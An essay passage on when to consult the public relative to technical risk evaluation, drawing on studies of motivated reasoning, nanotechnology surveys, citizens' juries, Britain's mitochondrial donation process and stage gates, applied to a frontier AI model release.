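Consulting people early may make them less open to later evidence, because they have already given an opinion. The likely cause is motivated reasoning, in which people readily accept evidence for a view they already hold and look for faults in evidence against it, often without noticing.

In 2011, the political scientists James Druckman and Toby Bolsen reported experiments on people's opinions of carbon nanotubes (microscopic tubes of carbon atoms) and GM food. They found that once people had formed a clear opinion of a technology, they interpreted later facts about it in a biased way. Adding facts to an argument also did little to make it more persuasive.

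The same thing could happen with GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% refusal rate for hostile hacking requests. Someone who had welcomed the model in August could see a great improvement on the previous model, while someone who had feared it could see a system that still helps an attacker about one time in twelve.

People who disagree about a result aren't necessarily biased, though. In the earlier worked example, a clean test result left a risk of 1.2% for a person who started at 5%, and about 5.3% for a person who started at 20%. They still disagree, but both have updated correctly by the same rule:

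odds after = odds before × (chance of a clean result if dangerous ÷ chance of a clean result if harmless)

For that test, the fraction in brackets is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Motivated reasoning changes the fraction. Suppose the person who started at 20% dislikes the clean result and decides that the test must miss 60% of dangerous models, not 20%. The fraction rises to 0.67, and the person's estimate of the remaining risk rises to about 14%. Organisers can make this kind of revision harder by asking participants how much they trust a test before telling them the result.

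Early contact with the public can also help people deal with later evidence. In *Counteracting the Politicization of Science*, Bolsen and Druckman (2015) ran survey experiments on nationally representative US samples to test ways of protecting scientific information when people with a political agenda cast doubt on it. Warning participants in advance weakened the effect of the politicised messages and made information about a scientific consensus more influential. Correcting the record afterwards also helped, but less, which Bolsen and Druckman had expected because of motivated reasoning.

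Comparing a warning with a correction is close to a direct test of order, since both do much the same job at different times. The comparison applies less well to frontier AI, where there is often no consensus to protect. But an organiser could still warn people in spring that a developer and its critics will probably both quote test results selectively in autumn.

Informing people early is therefore different from asking them early for a verdict. If the damage comes from committing to an opinion, organisers can avoid some of it by first asking only what people want to know and which harms worry them. Someone who has asked for tests on job losses has less to defend when the results arrive than someone who has said the model should never be released.

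### Balanced information about nanotechnology

In the early 2000s, US surveys found that most people had heard little about nanotechnology, but those who knew more about it tended to like it. Some researchers inferred that people would come to like it as they learned more. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, suspected that people would instead divide according to their values.

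They tested both ideas in December 2006 in an online experiment with 1,862 Americans. About 1,500 read only a two-sentence description of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on its possible benefits, such as better treatments for disease, and one on its possible risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles. Everyone then said whether the benefits or the risks would be greater, and whether the difference would be slight or large. Their answers gave a score from 1 to 4, where higher scores were more favourable to nanotechnology and 2.5 was the midpoint.

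Kahan and colleagues had also measured whether people favoured hierarchy or equality, and whether they were more individualist or more communitarian, meaning that they put more weight on the community. Combining the two measures gave four types of outlook.

| Group | Average without the two paragraphs | Average with them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | -0.01 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
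| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | -0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | -0.16 |

The groups moved in opposite directions, so the overall average barely differed. Egalitarian communitarians were slightly more favourable than hierarchical individualists without the two paragraphs, but 0.24 points less favourable with them. Kahan and colleagues explain this by arguing that individualists tend to dismiss technological risks because taking them seriously would justify restricting markets, while egalitarians and communitarians are more suspicious of industry. The part about communitarians fits the figures best, since both the hierarchical and egalitarian communitarians became more worried.

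*Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), which the team later published in *Nature Nanotechnology*, describes the evidence as strong, but the effect is not very large. The gap between the two most opposed groups changed by 0.32 points on a scale that spans three points, and both groups' averages stayed on the favourable side of the midpoint. Each group's average is also fairly imprecise, because the 350 people who read the paragraphs included only about 90 of each type on average.

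The experiment also compared some information with almost none, in a survey that took about ten minutes. Nobody discussed anything, so it couldn't test whether information has a different effect before discussion than after it. It therefore can't show that consulting late is better or worse than consulting early. It does suggest that an early survey can miss a disagreement that appears once people know more. Among the 1,500 people who read only the description, the four types almost agreed. Organisers who had polled only those people might have concluded that nanotechnology was unlikely to cause much conflict.

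The views of people who already know the subject could also mislead organisers. In the group without the extra paragraphs, 81% of those who had heard "some" or "a lot" about nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of everyone else. But the better-informed people were also less worried about guns, mad cow disease and pornography, which learning about nanotechnology can hardly have caused. Kahan and colleagues concluded that certain people are inclined both to worry less about risks and to read about new technology. They estimated that an African American who was average in other respects had a 10% chance of being familiar with nanotechnology, compared with 63% for a white man with a PhD and a strongly individualist outlook.

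In the experiment, people who had known little about nanotechnology were on average no more favourable after reading about it. This is a reason for anyone running an open consultation on AI not to treat the views of well-informed volunteers as a forecast of what others would think after learning the facts.

Organisers have some control over how much people divide. *Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility*, a second nanotechnology study by Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, recommends having speakers with diverse cultural outlooks present the information. A jury on an AI model might hear from a business owner who worries about the model and a campaigner who likes it. If jurors hear only from an enthusiastic executive and an alarmed activist, they may mainly learn which side people like them take.

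How people respond to evidence may also depend on which remedies they hear about. *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* reports that information about geoengineering, deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, helped to offset cultural division over climate science. A plausible reason is that people who dislike regulation find evidence of a problem less threatening if restricting industry isn't the only answer. Evaluators who publish evidence that a model is dangerous could therefore also describe several possible responses, such as better safeguards, restricted access and a delay. They would first have to work out which responses would help, which is a modest argument for letting evaluation get some way ahead of discussion.

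### Learning compared with talking

Goodin and Niemeyer's *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003) examines a citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, a disputed road through rainforest in Queensland, Australia. Jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion that followed. Goodin and Niemeyer think much of the deliberation happened in jurors' heads, as they took in what they heard and weighed it for themselves, a process they call "deliberation within". People who take part in mini-publics often change their minds, and the paper questions supporters' tendency to credit the discussion for this.

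If that is generally true, the people who write the briefing and choose the witnesses have more influence than the people who chair the discussion. It would also mean organisers could get some of the benefit without gathering everyone in a room, for example by giving survey respondents good material and time to think.

But this was one jury on one local issue, and the information came first, so jurors who had already changed their views a lot had less room to change them further during the discussion. To find out whether information matters more than discussion, researchers would need other juries that discussed the issue before learning about it. The jurors also knew that they would have to discuss the road with each other, which may have made them listen more carefully. Some of the apparent effect of the information may therefore have come from expecting the discussion.

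However, Equality by Lot's blog post *Citizens’ assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016) mentions research in which people who discussed the evidence changed their views more than people who only received it. This doesn't contradict Goodin and Niemeyer, because learning could cause most of the change in a jury while discussion still adds to it.

A related idea is that people become more moderate if they have to explain how a policy works, because they discover how little they understand. Organisers could easily ask for such explanations before the debate in a consultation begins. Fernbach and colleagues reported this effect in 2013, but three close replications failed, according to FORRT's *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, an entry in a database of replications. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, so they could not choose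 a convenient analysis afterwards. The entry also lists a 2023 study by Walker and colleagues, in which people took more extreme positions when they set out their understanding of a policy. Direct replications of Kahan and colleagues' nanotechnology experiment are hard to find, so its result also deserves some caution.

Even if learning accounts for most of the change in people's views, the date of a consultation still matters because it limits what a briefing can contain. In early August, for example, a briefing on Astra could not have included any test scores.

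### From individual opinions to a recommendation

Most of these findings concern what individuals think, but a citizens' jury produces a joint recommendation. A small change in individual opinion can matter a great deal to the group's answer or hardly at all. Suppose 25 jurors vote independently on whether to release a model, and putting the evidence first makes each of them five percentage points more likely to vote yes:

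| Each juror's chance of voting yes | Chance of a majority for release |
|---|---|
| 50%, rising to 55% | 50%, rising to about 69% |
| 65%, rising to 70% | About 94%, rising to about 98% |

The order of events therefore matters most when opinion is closely divided.

Equality by Lot argues that juries have a weakness because jurors don't vote independently after days of discussion. The argument comes from the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If each of 25 people has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 85% of the time. If they all follow one confident member, the group will be right only 60% of the time. On this view, people should hear balanced evidence and then vote without talking, because discussion can spread one person's mistake to everybody.

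Discussion can also spread one person's knowledge. A nurse on the jury may know how hospitals test their computer systems, and the others will learn this only if she tells them. Condorcet's argument also assumes there is a correct answer, which makes sense for "will these safeguards stop most attacks?" but much less for "how much risk should people accept?" Organisers could get some of the advantages of both independent judgement and discussion by asking jurors for private written judgements after the briefing and again after the discussion. They would then see what each stage had changed, and whether a few members had swayed the rest.

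Nobody seems to have directly tested the effect of timing by randomly assigning juries considering a real decision about a technology to receive evidence before or after discussion. Cost is probably part of the reason, because the result that matters is each jury's recommendation, so a jury of 20 people counts as one observation. Suppose changing the order raised the share of juries in favour of a release from 50% to 75%, a very large effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual standard of significance, researchers would need nearly 60 juries under each order, or more than 2,000 jurors in total.

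A cheaper experiment could at least measure the harm of asking too soon. Researchers could show several hundred people OpenAI's August notice about Astra and ask a random half whether the company should release the model. Two weeks later, everyone would read the September results, rate how convincing each one was and give a verdict on release. If those asked in August rated the results more one-sidedly than the other half, or disagreed more among themselves about release, that would be good evidence that organisers should wait until the tests are done to ask about it.

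## Alternating between evaluation and consultation

In an alternating process, evaluators and the public each take several turns, and what one group learns can change what the other does next. In GM Nation? and the first nuclear consultation, the public was consulted only once, before the main evidence was available.

The US National Research Council made the best-known case for working this way in *Understanding Risk*, its 1996 report on how officials should describe risks and decide what to do about them. The report's opening chapter, *The Idea of Risk Characterization* (National Academies Press), says that analysis and citizen involvement are "not separate steps to be carried out in sequence". This broke with the Red Book, in which experts summed up the science before anyone else used it.

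The Council worried about agencies that do good science on the wrong question. In 1994 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) completed a $6 million reassessment of the chemical dioxin, but scientists still disagreed about how strongly it causes cancer. The Council doubted that an answer would have settled much. Officials deciding whether to allow a waste incinerator also need to consider the other chemicals it emits and whether it is fair to build it in a neighbourhood that already has several toxic sites.

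Some people who lived near an incinerator in East Liverpool, Ohio, objected that the definitive risk study had to wait for test burns. They feared that by then the company would have spent so much money that the government could not refuse permission. Developers of frontier models can likewise do their most informative tests only after they have paid for training.

The Council also held that non-experts produce knowledge. In the central chapter, *Integrating Analysis and Deliberation*, it pointed out that coal miners and air traffic controllers know things about their daily work that a risk model may have to include. But the Council thought the most extensive alternation suited only a few decisions.

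### What each side contributes

The Council divides a risk decision into steps and argues that both experts and affected people have something to add at each one.

| Step | What experts can add | What affected people can add |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the problem | News that a hazard exists, and which remedies are feasible | Other ways to define the problem |
| Designing the process | Who is exposed, including people who don't know it | Who should take part, and what to analyse |
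| Choosing options and outcomes | Which options are impossible, and which effects are large | Options and effects the experts missed, and how much each one matters |
| Gathering information | Measurements and models | Facts from experience, and questions about what the results mean |
| Summing up | What is known and where experts disagree | Whether the summary answers their questions |

A negotiation over drinking water shows how much the framing can matter. Water suppliers use chlorine to kill germs, but it reacts with natural material in the water to form by-products, some of which cause cancer. The EPA described this as a trade-off in which reducing one risk might increase the other. It expected a lawsuit over almost any rule it proposed, so in 1992 it invited the main interest groups to negotiate one. *Six Cases in Risk Analysis and Characterization*, an appendix to the Council's report,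 describes the negotiation.

Some of the 18 negotiators rejected the EPA's framing. They argued that suppliers who removed the natural material first would need less chlorine and could avoid much of the trade-off. Twenty-three experts briefed the group, and new data suggested that protecting rivers and reservoirs would help but would not be enough. The negotiators never agreed on how to define the problem, but they did agree on criteria for a good rule, such as protecting health, treating communities fairly and being affordable.

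The negotiators and their technical advisers then took turns for months. When the advisers had estimated what each treatment would cost a household, the negotiators asked for the national cost. The advisers said they couldn't estimate it without better information on untreated water across the country. The missing data kept causing problems, so the group proposed a rule requiring large suppliers to collect it. The group also proposed a pollution-prevention rule and limits on the by-products, a combination nobody had expected at the start.

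The limits were provisional, and the negotiators planned to meet again once they had the data. Those who wanted stricter rules insisted that the draft set very low limits for the second stage, so that everyone would have a reason to come back. A government could do something similar with frontier AI by setting a provisional risk threshold, requiring developers to report the data it lacks, and announcing a much stricter threshold that will apply unless the parties negotiate another.

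In 1992 California began a project to rank environmental problems by risk so that the state could set priorities, but it ran into trouble because of how the process was designed. Three technical committees would rank risks to human health, ecology and social welfare, while three others considered policy options and legal and economic limits. The two sets of committees were to meet only near the end, at a two-day symposium.

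Critics soon complained that the technical committees might overlook questions of fairness. An estimate of the risk to California's whole population, for instance, can hide that a few communities bear most of it. The state added an environmental justice committee and let the committees exchange ideas as they worked. The project then accepted the new committee's proposal to make equity a criterion for ranking risks, but rejected its proposal for a pollution prevention criterion.

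Trade organisations complained to the press and the governor's office that the project took account of "people's values, opinion, fears, and anxieties". It was an election year, and the state released the final report without publicising it or, apparently, using its rankings. Mixing the committees broadened the analysis but may have reduced the project's political support, though it is hard to know whether the state would have used a narrower report.

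### How weights can change a technical result

The Florida Power Corporation's search for a power plant site shows most clearly how public values can enter a calculation. In the late 1980s the company wanted to build a 3,000-megawatt coal-fired plant in Florida or the southern parts of Georgia and Alabama. It set up an advisory group of eight prominent people, including environmental and business leaders, to work alongside its own panel of managers and staff.

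Company staff and consultants first narrowed the region to 172 areas. The two groups then listed the criteria they cared about and gave each one a weight, and the consultants used these to score every area:

score = (weight 1 × rating 1) + (weight 2 × rating 2) + …

The company panel had given wetlands a weight of 54 out of about 100. After the advisers gave them 15 and explained why, the company panel lowered its own weight to 14.

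A change that large can reverse a ranking even if the ecologists' ratings stay the same. Suppose area A gets 10 out of 10 for sparing wetlands and 4 for everything else, while area B gets 5 and 7. With 54% of the weight on wetlands, A wins by 7.2 to 5.9. With 14%, B wins by 6.7 to 4.8.

The advisers also added a criterion that the company had missed. The company preferred sites far from people, but the advisers feared that a plant in a remote place would encourage sprawl. They gave the highest weight to building it close to land that development had already disturbed. The site the company eventually chose was remote but not environmentally attractive.

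After comparing weights, the two groups agreed on 55 of the 172 areas. The company kept these and six more that only one group had selected, for a total of 61. Later rounds reduced the list to 21, then 6, and finally one preferred site and two alternates. The consultants saved time and money by collecting detailed data only on areas still on the list. AI evaluators could similarly run cheap tests for many possible harms, ask people which results worry them most, and run expensive tests only on those.

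The Florida search had limits. The eight advisers were not a cross-section of the region, they started from criteria the company had drafted, and they helped decide where to build a coal plant, not whether to build one.

A method developed by Ortwin Renn and colleagues involves more ordinary citizens by assigning each stage to a different group. First, interest groups list the options and the outcomes they care about, including every outcome that any group mentions. Next, experts estimate how each option would affect each outcome. They answer individually, discuss their answers and repeat the process, looking for agreement or at least a clear account of why they disagree. Finally, a panel of citizens, who may be chosen by lot, watches videos of experts with different views, can ask for more analysis, and recommends what to do. Ideally, the agency has promised in advance to follow the recommendation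 if it can.

This would suit frontier AI quite well. Companies and campaigners know a lot about the possible benefits and harms of a model, so they can help draw up the list. They also have strong interests in the outcome, which is a good reason to let other people make the recommendation.

The evidence for all of these methods is thin. The Council says that in many of its examples "careful evaluations were not done", and that there were no clear definitions of success. It reports that organisers in Western Europe had used Renn's method with some success, but says neither this method nor Florida's had enough of a record to recommend with confidence. The Florida plant was going through licensing without opposition when the Council wrote, and two advisers who might normally have fought the company had publicly supported the process. That is encouraging, but nobody ran a similar search without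 advisers for comparison.

### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

British officials later alternated between evaluation and consultation on a much more controversial technology, and left a fuller record of each round. Mitochondria produce most of a cell's energy and carry a small amount of their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. About one in 6,500 babies is born with a severe mitochondrial disease, which can be fatal in infancy and has no cure.

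Researchers in Newcastle and elsewhere were developing two IVF techniques to prevent this. Both move the parents' main genetic material into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. Maternal spindle transfer does this before fertilisation, and pronuclear transfer does it just after. The child gets about 0.1% of its DNA from the donor, and a daughter can pass that DNA on to her own children.

British law did not allow either technique in treatment. In 2008 Parliament had given ministers the power to propose an exception, and the government of the day promised to wait until the techniques were safe and effective. According to the Department of Health's *Mitochondrial Donation* (2014), researchers asked the government to use this power in 2010. The process then went as follows:

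| Date | What happened | What it passed to the next round |
|---|---|---|
| February to April 2011 | A panel of experts reviewed the science | No evidence that the techniques were unsafe, and a list of experiments still to do |
| January to December 2012 | The fertility regulator planned and ran a public dialogue on the ethics | General support, with concerns about safety, donors and regulation |
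| January to March 2013 | The expert panel reviewed new results, and the regulator sent these and the dialogue's findings to ministers | A revised list of experiments and advice on how to regulate treatment |
| February to May 2014 | The government consulted on draft rules | 1,857 responses |
| By June 2014 | The expert panel reported for a third time | Progress on the experiments, some of which remained critical |
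| 2015 | Parliament voted to allow the techniques | A legal route to treatment, with a licence for the clinic and approval case by case |
| 2025 | Doctors reported births after treatment | Evidence about actual children |

The first review gave the public something definite to discuss. The experts knew what the techniques involved and who might benefit, and had identified the main gaps in the evidence. But they had not recommended going ahead with treatment, so the public's views could still affect the decision. In a press notice announcing the dialogue, *Government to seek public views on changing the law to find cures*, ministers said they wanted to hear from the public before considering any change in the law.

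The regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), used several forms of consultation at once. Participedia, an online collection of case studies in public participation, describes workshops in Newcastle, Cardiff and London with about 30 people each. Each group met for two days. On the first day participants learned the biology from a scientist, and on the second they discussed the ethics with a bioethicist and gave their views at three points. The HFEA also commissioned interviews with a representative sample of 979 members of the public, held two open meetings, collected 1,836 responses to an open questionnaire and heard from seven people affected by the disease. The project cost £220,000.

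The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, also published a report on the ethics of the techniques in June 2012, just before the workshops. According to its *HFEA announces advice to Government on mitochondrial replacement techniques*, the council wanted to air the ethical considerations before the dialogue began.

Workshop participants broadly supported the techniques, on conditions such as parents being free to choose treatment and hearing about the risks and uncertainties first. Civil Service Quarterly's *Public dialogue* (2015) confirms that the dialogue informed the HFEA's advice, on which the government then based its draft regulations.

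### What changed between the expert reviews

The expert panel published its list of necessary experiments, so anyone could check in the next review what had happened to them. In 2011 the panel considered three critical: trying spindle transfer in human eggs and then fertilising them, comparing embryos from pronuclear transfer with ordinary IVF embryos, and showing that pronuclear transfer produced normal offspring in monkeys.

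By March 2013 researchers had done the first experiment, using 65 donated eggs. About half were fertilised abnormally, but the rest developed about as well as untreated eggs. The second experiment was under way. The panel dropped the third because monkey eggs had turned out to be a poor guide to human ones (HFEA, *Scientific review of the safety and efficacy of methods to avoid mitochondrial disease*, 2013). It also added a requirement to study how faulty and healthy mitochondria are distributed among an embryo's cells.

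In all three reviews the panel concluded that the evidence did not suggest the techniques were unsafe, which is a weaker claim than saying they are safe. In its *Third scientific review* (2014) the panel still wanted critical experiments before anyone offered treatment, but added that research can never answer every question in advance.

The public's influence on the experiments is much harder to see than its influence on the regulations. The panel considered only the science, and gave scientific reasons for changing its list. Participants' worries about safety may have encouraged ministers to ask for another review, but the experts had already called for more research in 2011. Information mostly went from the experts to the public, and from both to the government. To alternate more fully, the HFEA would also have asked workshop participants what evidence of safety they wanted, and passed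 their answers to the panel.

### Objections to the process

Some people opposed the techniques however safe they were, so more laboratory work could not answer their objections. The Catholic Medical Association (2014) completely opposed pronuclear transfer because it destroys one embryo to help create another. Other critics said that the techniques resembled cloning or would genetically modify human beings and their descendants.

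By 2014, objections in principle had also become harder to raise, because the government's consultation that year was about the details of the regulations and no longer about whether to allow the techniques. This is a normal way to make progress, since otherwise every round would reopen the first question. But from an opponent's point of view, each favourable round can narrow the scope of the next, and there may never be a round in which a "no" has the same effect.

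Even the name became friendlier. The 2012 dialogue was about "mitochondria replacement" and the 2014 consultation about "mitochondrial donation".

Some workshop participants in Cardiff doubted that the government would really use their views. *Evaluation of the project* (Watermeyer and Rowe, 2013), the independent assessment that reports these doubts, still rated the workshops "highly successful". Watermeyer and Rowe found more problems with the wording and order of questions in the survey and other consultation exercises, and thought the different parts of the project could have informed each other more. They finished their evaluation in July 2013, well before the government made its decision, so they could only infer that the dialogue would help make that decision better informed.

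Ministers used the workshops to answer later criticism. *Mitochondrial Replacement (Public Safety) Debate* (2014), a parliamentary record reprinted by Parallel Parliament, quotes a minister telling MPs that most people supported the techniques after hearing a full explanation. This is fair evidence of what informed people thought, although the organisers chose the explanation. The minister also said that people who commented on the draft regulations broadly supported them, but this is weaker evidence because they had chosen to respond.

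People on the other side thought the process was too slow. In July 2013 ministers said they would publish draft regulations that autumn, according to Parallel Parliament's *Mitochondria Replacement* (2013), but the draft did not appear until February 2014. After the consultation the government promised to go ahead but gave no date. Doug Turnbull, one of the Newcastle researchers, asked for "a firm timetable" and said, "We have patients waiting", in a statement from Newcastle University (2014). Patients' advocates had already made their case in 2012, when a charity representative whose daughter had died of the disease spoke at one of the open meetings.

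Scientists estimated that treatment could help around ten children a year, so if the techniques worked, waiting would leave some children without help. But doctors could not know whether the techniques worked until they had treated someone, and a serious failure would have harmed children who had no say in the decision.

The final arrangement dealt with part of this problem by splitting the decision in two. Parliament decided whether the techniques should be legal, and the HFEA decides whether a clinic is ready and whether a particular patient should have the treatment. MPs could vote before some experiments were finished because their vote alone did not allow anyone to start treatment.

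### A stage gate for a climate experiment

Another way to alternate is to use a stage gate, which stops a project at a fixed point until it meets set conditions. British research funders used one in 2011 for SPICE, a project on whether particles sprayed high in the atmosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The team wanted to test part of the equipment by spraying water from a hose attached to a balloon about a kilometre up.

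An independent panel reviewed the plan against five conditions. The team had to show that the test was safe and complied with regulations, and that the project's purpose would be clear to everyone concerned. It also had to describe how people might use the technology and find ways to learn what the public thought of it. The panel was satisfied about safety and regulations but wanted more work on the other three. The funders postponed the test, and in 2012 the team cancelled it, partly because of concerns about a patent application.

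Spraying a little water was nearly harmless, so an ordinary safety review would probably have allowed the test. The gate made the team consider what the test might lead to.

The weakness of a stage gate is that the panel judges on the public's behalf. A team can meet a condition about learning what people think without changing its plans. For a frontier model, a gate could come before a large training run or before a company widens access to advanced cyber functions. Its conditions would need to require the developer to show what it had changed after the consultation, or explain why it had changed nothing.

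### Cost, drift and closure

The simplest problem with alternation is that every round takes money and effort. The Florida advisers attended all-day meetings for about a year, but the company still had to leave them out of two of the five phases because they could not do more. In California, volunteers worked hard on rankings that the state then set aside, and the Council feared that many would not want to take part again.

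A long process can also drift away from what people first discussed. Mitochondrial donation was fairly safe from this because the two techniques changed little for years and nobody could legally use them in the meantime. Frontier AI changes faster. The HFEA took eight months to get from its first workshops to its advice, whereas GPT-6 Astra had a successor after eleven weeks. A citizens' jury on Astra that took as long as the HFEA could have spent most of its time on a product that customers had already replaced.

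Organisers can reduce this drift by using the alternation to set general rules instead of to assess single models, much as Parliament and the HFEA divided their work. The public and the evaluators could take several turns to set a threshold for acceptable risk and decide what evidence a developer must provide. A regulator could then check each new model against these rules in a few weeks, and reopen the discussion if a model had abilities that nobody had considered.

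The hardest problem is deciding when to stop. There is always another experiment to run or another group to hear, and the Council notes that people on all sides of risk disputes have asked for more analysis or discussion simply to delay a decision. It recommends that participants agree before a discussion starts on the rules for closing it. They could decide by majority vote, give everyone a veto, or use a "half veto", under which any two people can block a decision.

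These rules lead to very different processes. Suppose six people decide after each round whether to finish, and each has a 20% chance of wanting to continue, independently of the others and of what happened before. If q is the chance that the group continues, it will need 1/(1 − q) rounds on average:

| Who can keep the discussion open | Chance of another round | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
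| Any one person | 74% | 3.8 |
| Any two people | 34% | 1.5 |
| A majority of at least four | 2% | 1.0 |

If any one person can keep the discussion open, someone who benefits from delay would never let it end. But closing it by majority vote has a drawback too, because the losers may take their case elsewhere. In the drinking-water negotiation, the representative of small rural suppliers left after the others rejected his proposals. His group then lobbied Congress, and the Senate passed amendments to ease the burden on small suppliers, although the bill failed for other reasons.

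Ending a discussion too early can also destroy trust, particularly if people think the agency was only looking for an excuse to stop. The Council suggests continuing until everyone has had a fair chance to speak and to hear the others, and until the important information is available. Agencies also sometimes prolong the process by asking for more analysis to avoid deciding.

A deadline helps with this, but somebody also has to decide what happens if the process is unfinished by then. If the developer may release its model anyway, it gains by answering evaluators' questions slowly, but if it has to wait, opponents of the release gain by asking more questions.

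## How stakes, uncertainty and expertise change the order

Nobody could run an alternating process for every change to an AI model. Several researchers have therefore proposed matching the amount of discussion to the decision, so that a small software update gets little and a nuclear waste site gets a lot. Their proposals differ on what justifies involving more people: high stakes, uncertain facts or disagreement about values.

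### Matching the process to the decision

Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993), in *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, sort problems by how uncertain the facts are and how much is at stake. When both are low, standard methods work, and other specialists and users can check the results. At a middle level, the work is more like a doctor's or an engineer's, because each case is unique and skilled people can reasonably disagree. Two safety engineers, for example, will probably produce different hazard analyses of the same complex plant. When either uncertainty or stakes are high, Funtowicz and Ravetz call the problem "post-normal" and want everyone with a stake in it to help check the evidence, as an "extended peer community".

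They expect this to make the science better as well as more democratic. Local residents noticed a pattern in the vague symptoms of Lyme disease before anyone had identified the disease. Residents may also know which measurements matter. A regulator may be satisfied with the average level of a toxic substance, although the average can hide short peaks that cause the harm.

In 1993 Funtowicz and Ravetz used the term extended peer community to mean people with a stake in an issue, who are not a cross-section of the population. The University of Copenhagen's *Post-Normal Science*, a recent restatement, describes the community as "ordinary people" with useful experience. The difference matters for AI because a meeting of stakeholders might consist mostly of companies and campaigners.

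Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn, in *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management* (2002), look more closely at why a risk is hard to judge. They assign a different kind of discussion to each of three difficulties:

- Complexity means that causes and effects are hard to trace. Experts should argue about the facts among themselves.
- Uncertainty means that serious doubts remain after the experts have done their best. Experts, regulators and stakeholders should discuss how cautious to be, since too much caution and too little both have costs.
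- Ambiguity means that people interpret the same evidence differently, or disagree about whether a risk is acceptable. This calls for a wider public discussion of values.

Gene Rowe and Lynn Frewer say in *Public Participation Methods* (2000) that organisers should involve the public as early as is reasonable, which means as soon as value judgements become important.

The National Academies' *Understanding Risk*, the 1996 report that made the case for alternating between consultation and technical evaluation, reserves the fullest process for one-off decisions with wide effects, such as whether to store America's high-level nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain. Agencies make thousands of routine decisions a year, such as whether to accept a blood donor. For these, the report recommends a broad discussion of the general procedure, with appeals in individual cases and regular public review. Decisions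 about power plants fall in between. They affect many people but resemble earlier decisions, so an agency can standardise part of the process and adapt the rest. Most frontier AI releases probably belong in this middle group.

All these researchers would leave the public out of most routine decisions and involve people early when values are in dispute. But they would disagree about how to handle a risk that almost everyone agrees is terrible, such as an engineered pandemic. Funtowicz and Ravetz would consider the high stakes reason enough to involve everyone with an interest in the decision. Klinke and Renn would see uncertainty as the main difficulty and have a smaller group discuss how cautious to be. They would include the wider public if people also disagreed about, for instance, how much useful biology research to give up for safety.

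Rowe and Frewer's rule is difficult to apply to AI because evaluators make value judgements as soon as they choose which harms to test for. Taken literally, the rule would require public consultation to come first in every evaluation. It is more useful if organisers apply it to each choice separately and consult the public on those where people are likely to disagree.

*Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) applies similar ideas to AI policy. It argues that regulating AI is so complex, ambiguous and contested that policymakers should treat it more as a matter for deliberation than as a technical problem. In its framework, people first agree on rules and procedures, then debate what a system means for society, and finally someone makes a decision and is accountable for it. This seems sensible for AI policy in general. But a particular test can be complex without being ambiguous, and Klinke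 and Renn would leave most of such a test to experts.

There is little evidence about which scheme produces the best decisions. The National Academies' *Public Participation*, a later review, found that the success of participation varied considerably with the context and the process. The processes differed in who took part, when they did so and how much effort they put in, so it is hard to isolate the effect of timing.

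Applying a scheme also requires classifying the decision first, and a developer in a hurry has a reason to call a release routine. Even an honest developer may not know the right classification in advance. OpenAI, for example, learned from tests late in the process that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level. The National Academies recommend treating the first classification as tentative and looking for signs of future controversy, such as a clear divide between those who benefit and those who don't, involuntary exposure to the risk, and low trust in the responsible organisation.

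### The dispute over expertise

These schemes don't settle who is competent to judge what. Scholars in science studies had shown that science often cannot settle public disputes, partly because politicians need an answer before scientists agree. Many inferred that ordinary citizens should have more say in technical matters. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Collins and Evans argued that their field had gone too far, leaving no grounds for ever limiting who could join a technical decision. They wanted to separate expertise from political rights, which would sometimes mean more public involvement and sometimes less.

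Collins and Evans discuss Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, rain left radioactive caesium on the hills, and the government restricted sales of sheep. Official scientists first expected the problem to pass within weeks because they had relied on how caesium behaves in clay soils. In the peaty soil of the hills, it kept getting into the grass. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew how their sheep grazed and saw practical flaws in the scientists' experiments. Collins and Evans count such people as experts, but not somebody who knows nothing about either sheep or radiation.

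Collins and Evans distinguish "contributory" expertise, which lets a person do the work of a field, from "interactional" expertise, which lets a person talk competently with those who do it. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), they also distinguish the technical phase of a decision, in which people take part because of what they know, from the political phase, in which they take part because they are citizens. *Expertise Revisited II* adds that interactional expertise is only rarely relevant when citizens want to intervene in the technical phase. Learning to talk like a virologist would therefore not usually qualify a juror to take part in a virology test. The phases are different kinds of discussion, so the technical one need not come first.

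Jasanoff (2003), in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, and Wynne, in a separate reply, objected that defining the technical question is already political. In Cumbria, official scientists studied how long the caesium fallout from Chernobyl would last, but farmers suspected that some of the caesium had come from the nearby Sellafield nuclear complex. If scientists had invited farmers only to advise on grazing, the farmers would have had no obvious chance to raise this.

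*The Future of Science Governance* (Chilvers and Macnaghten, 2011) provides some evidence for this objection. It reviewed 17 British public dialogues on subjects such as nanotechnology, stem cells and the forensic use of DNA. Participants questioned the purposes of research and the motives of those involved, and worried that technology was moving faster than ethical and regulatory oversight. They also felt excluded from decisions about which research to fund. The review found that institutions had at least partly responded to the wish for inclusion, but less clearly to the worries about purpose and speed. This suggests that people discussing a technology often raise matters that a narrow technical question leaves out, though it does not show that they would have answered the technical question better.

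Neither side rejects expertise. Jasanoff, for instance, wants "more inclusive processes for framing policy questions" and more humility about where science falls short. But her argument makes it hard to say when experts can stop discussing a question and start answering it. A developer could also use her argument to dismiss a worrying test result on the grounds that somebody else had framed the test.

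### Two evaluations compared

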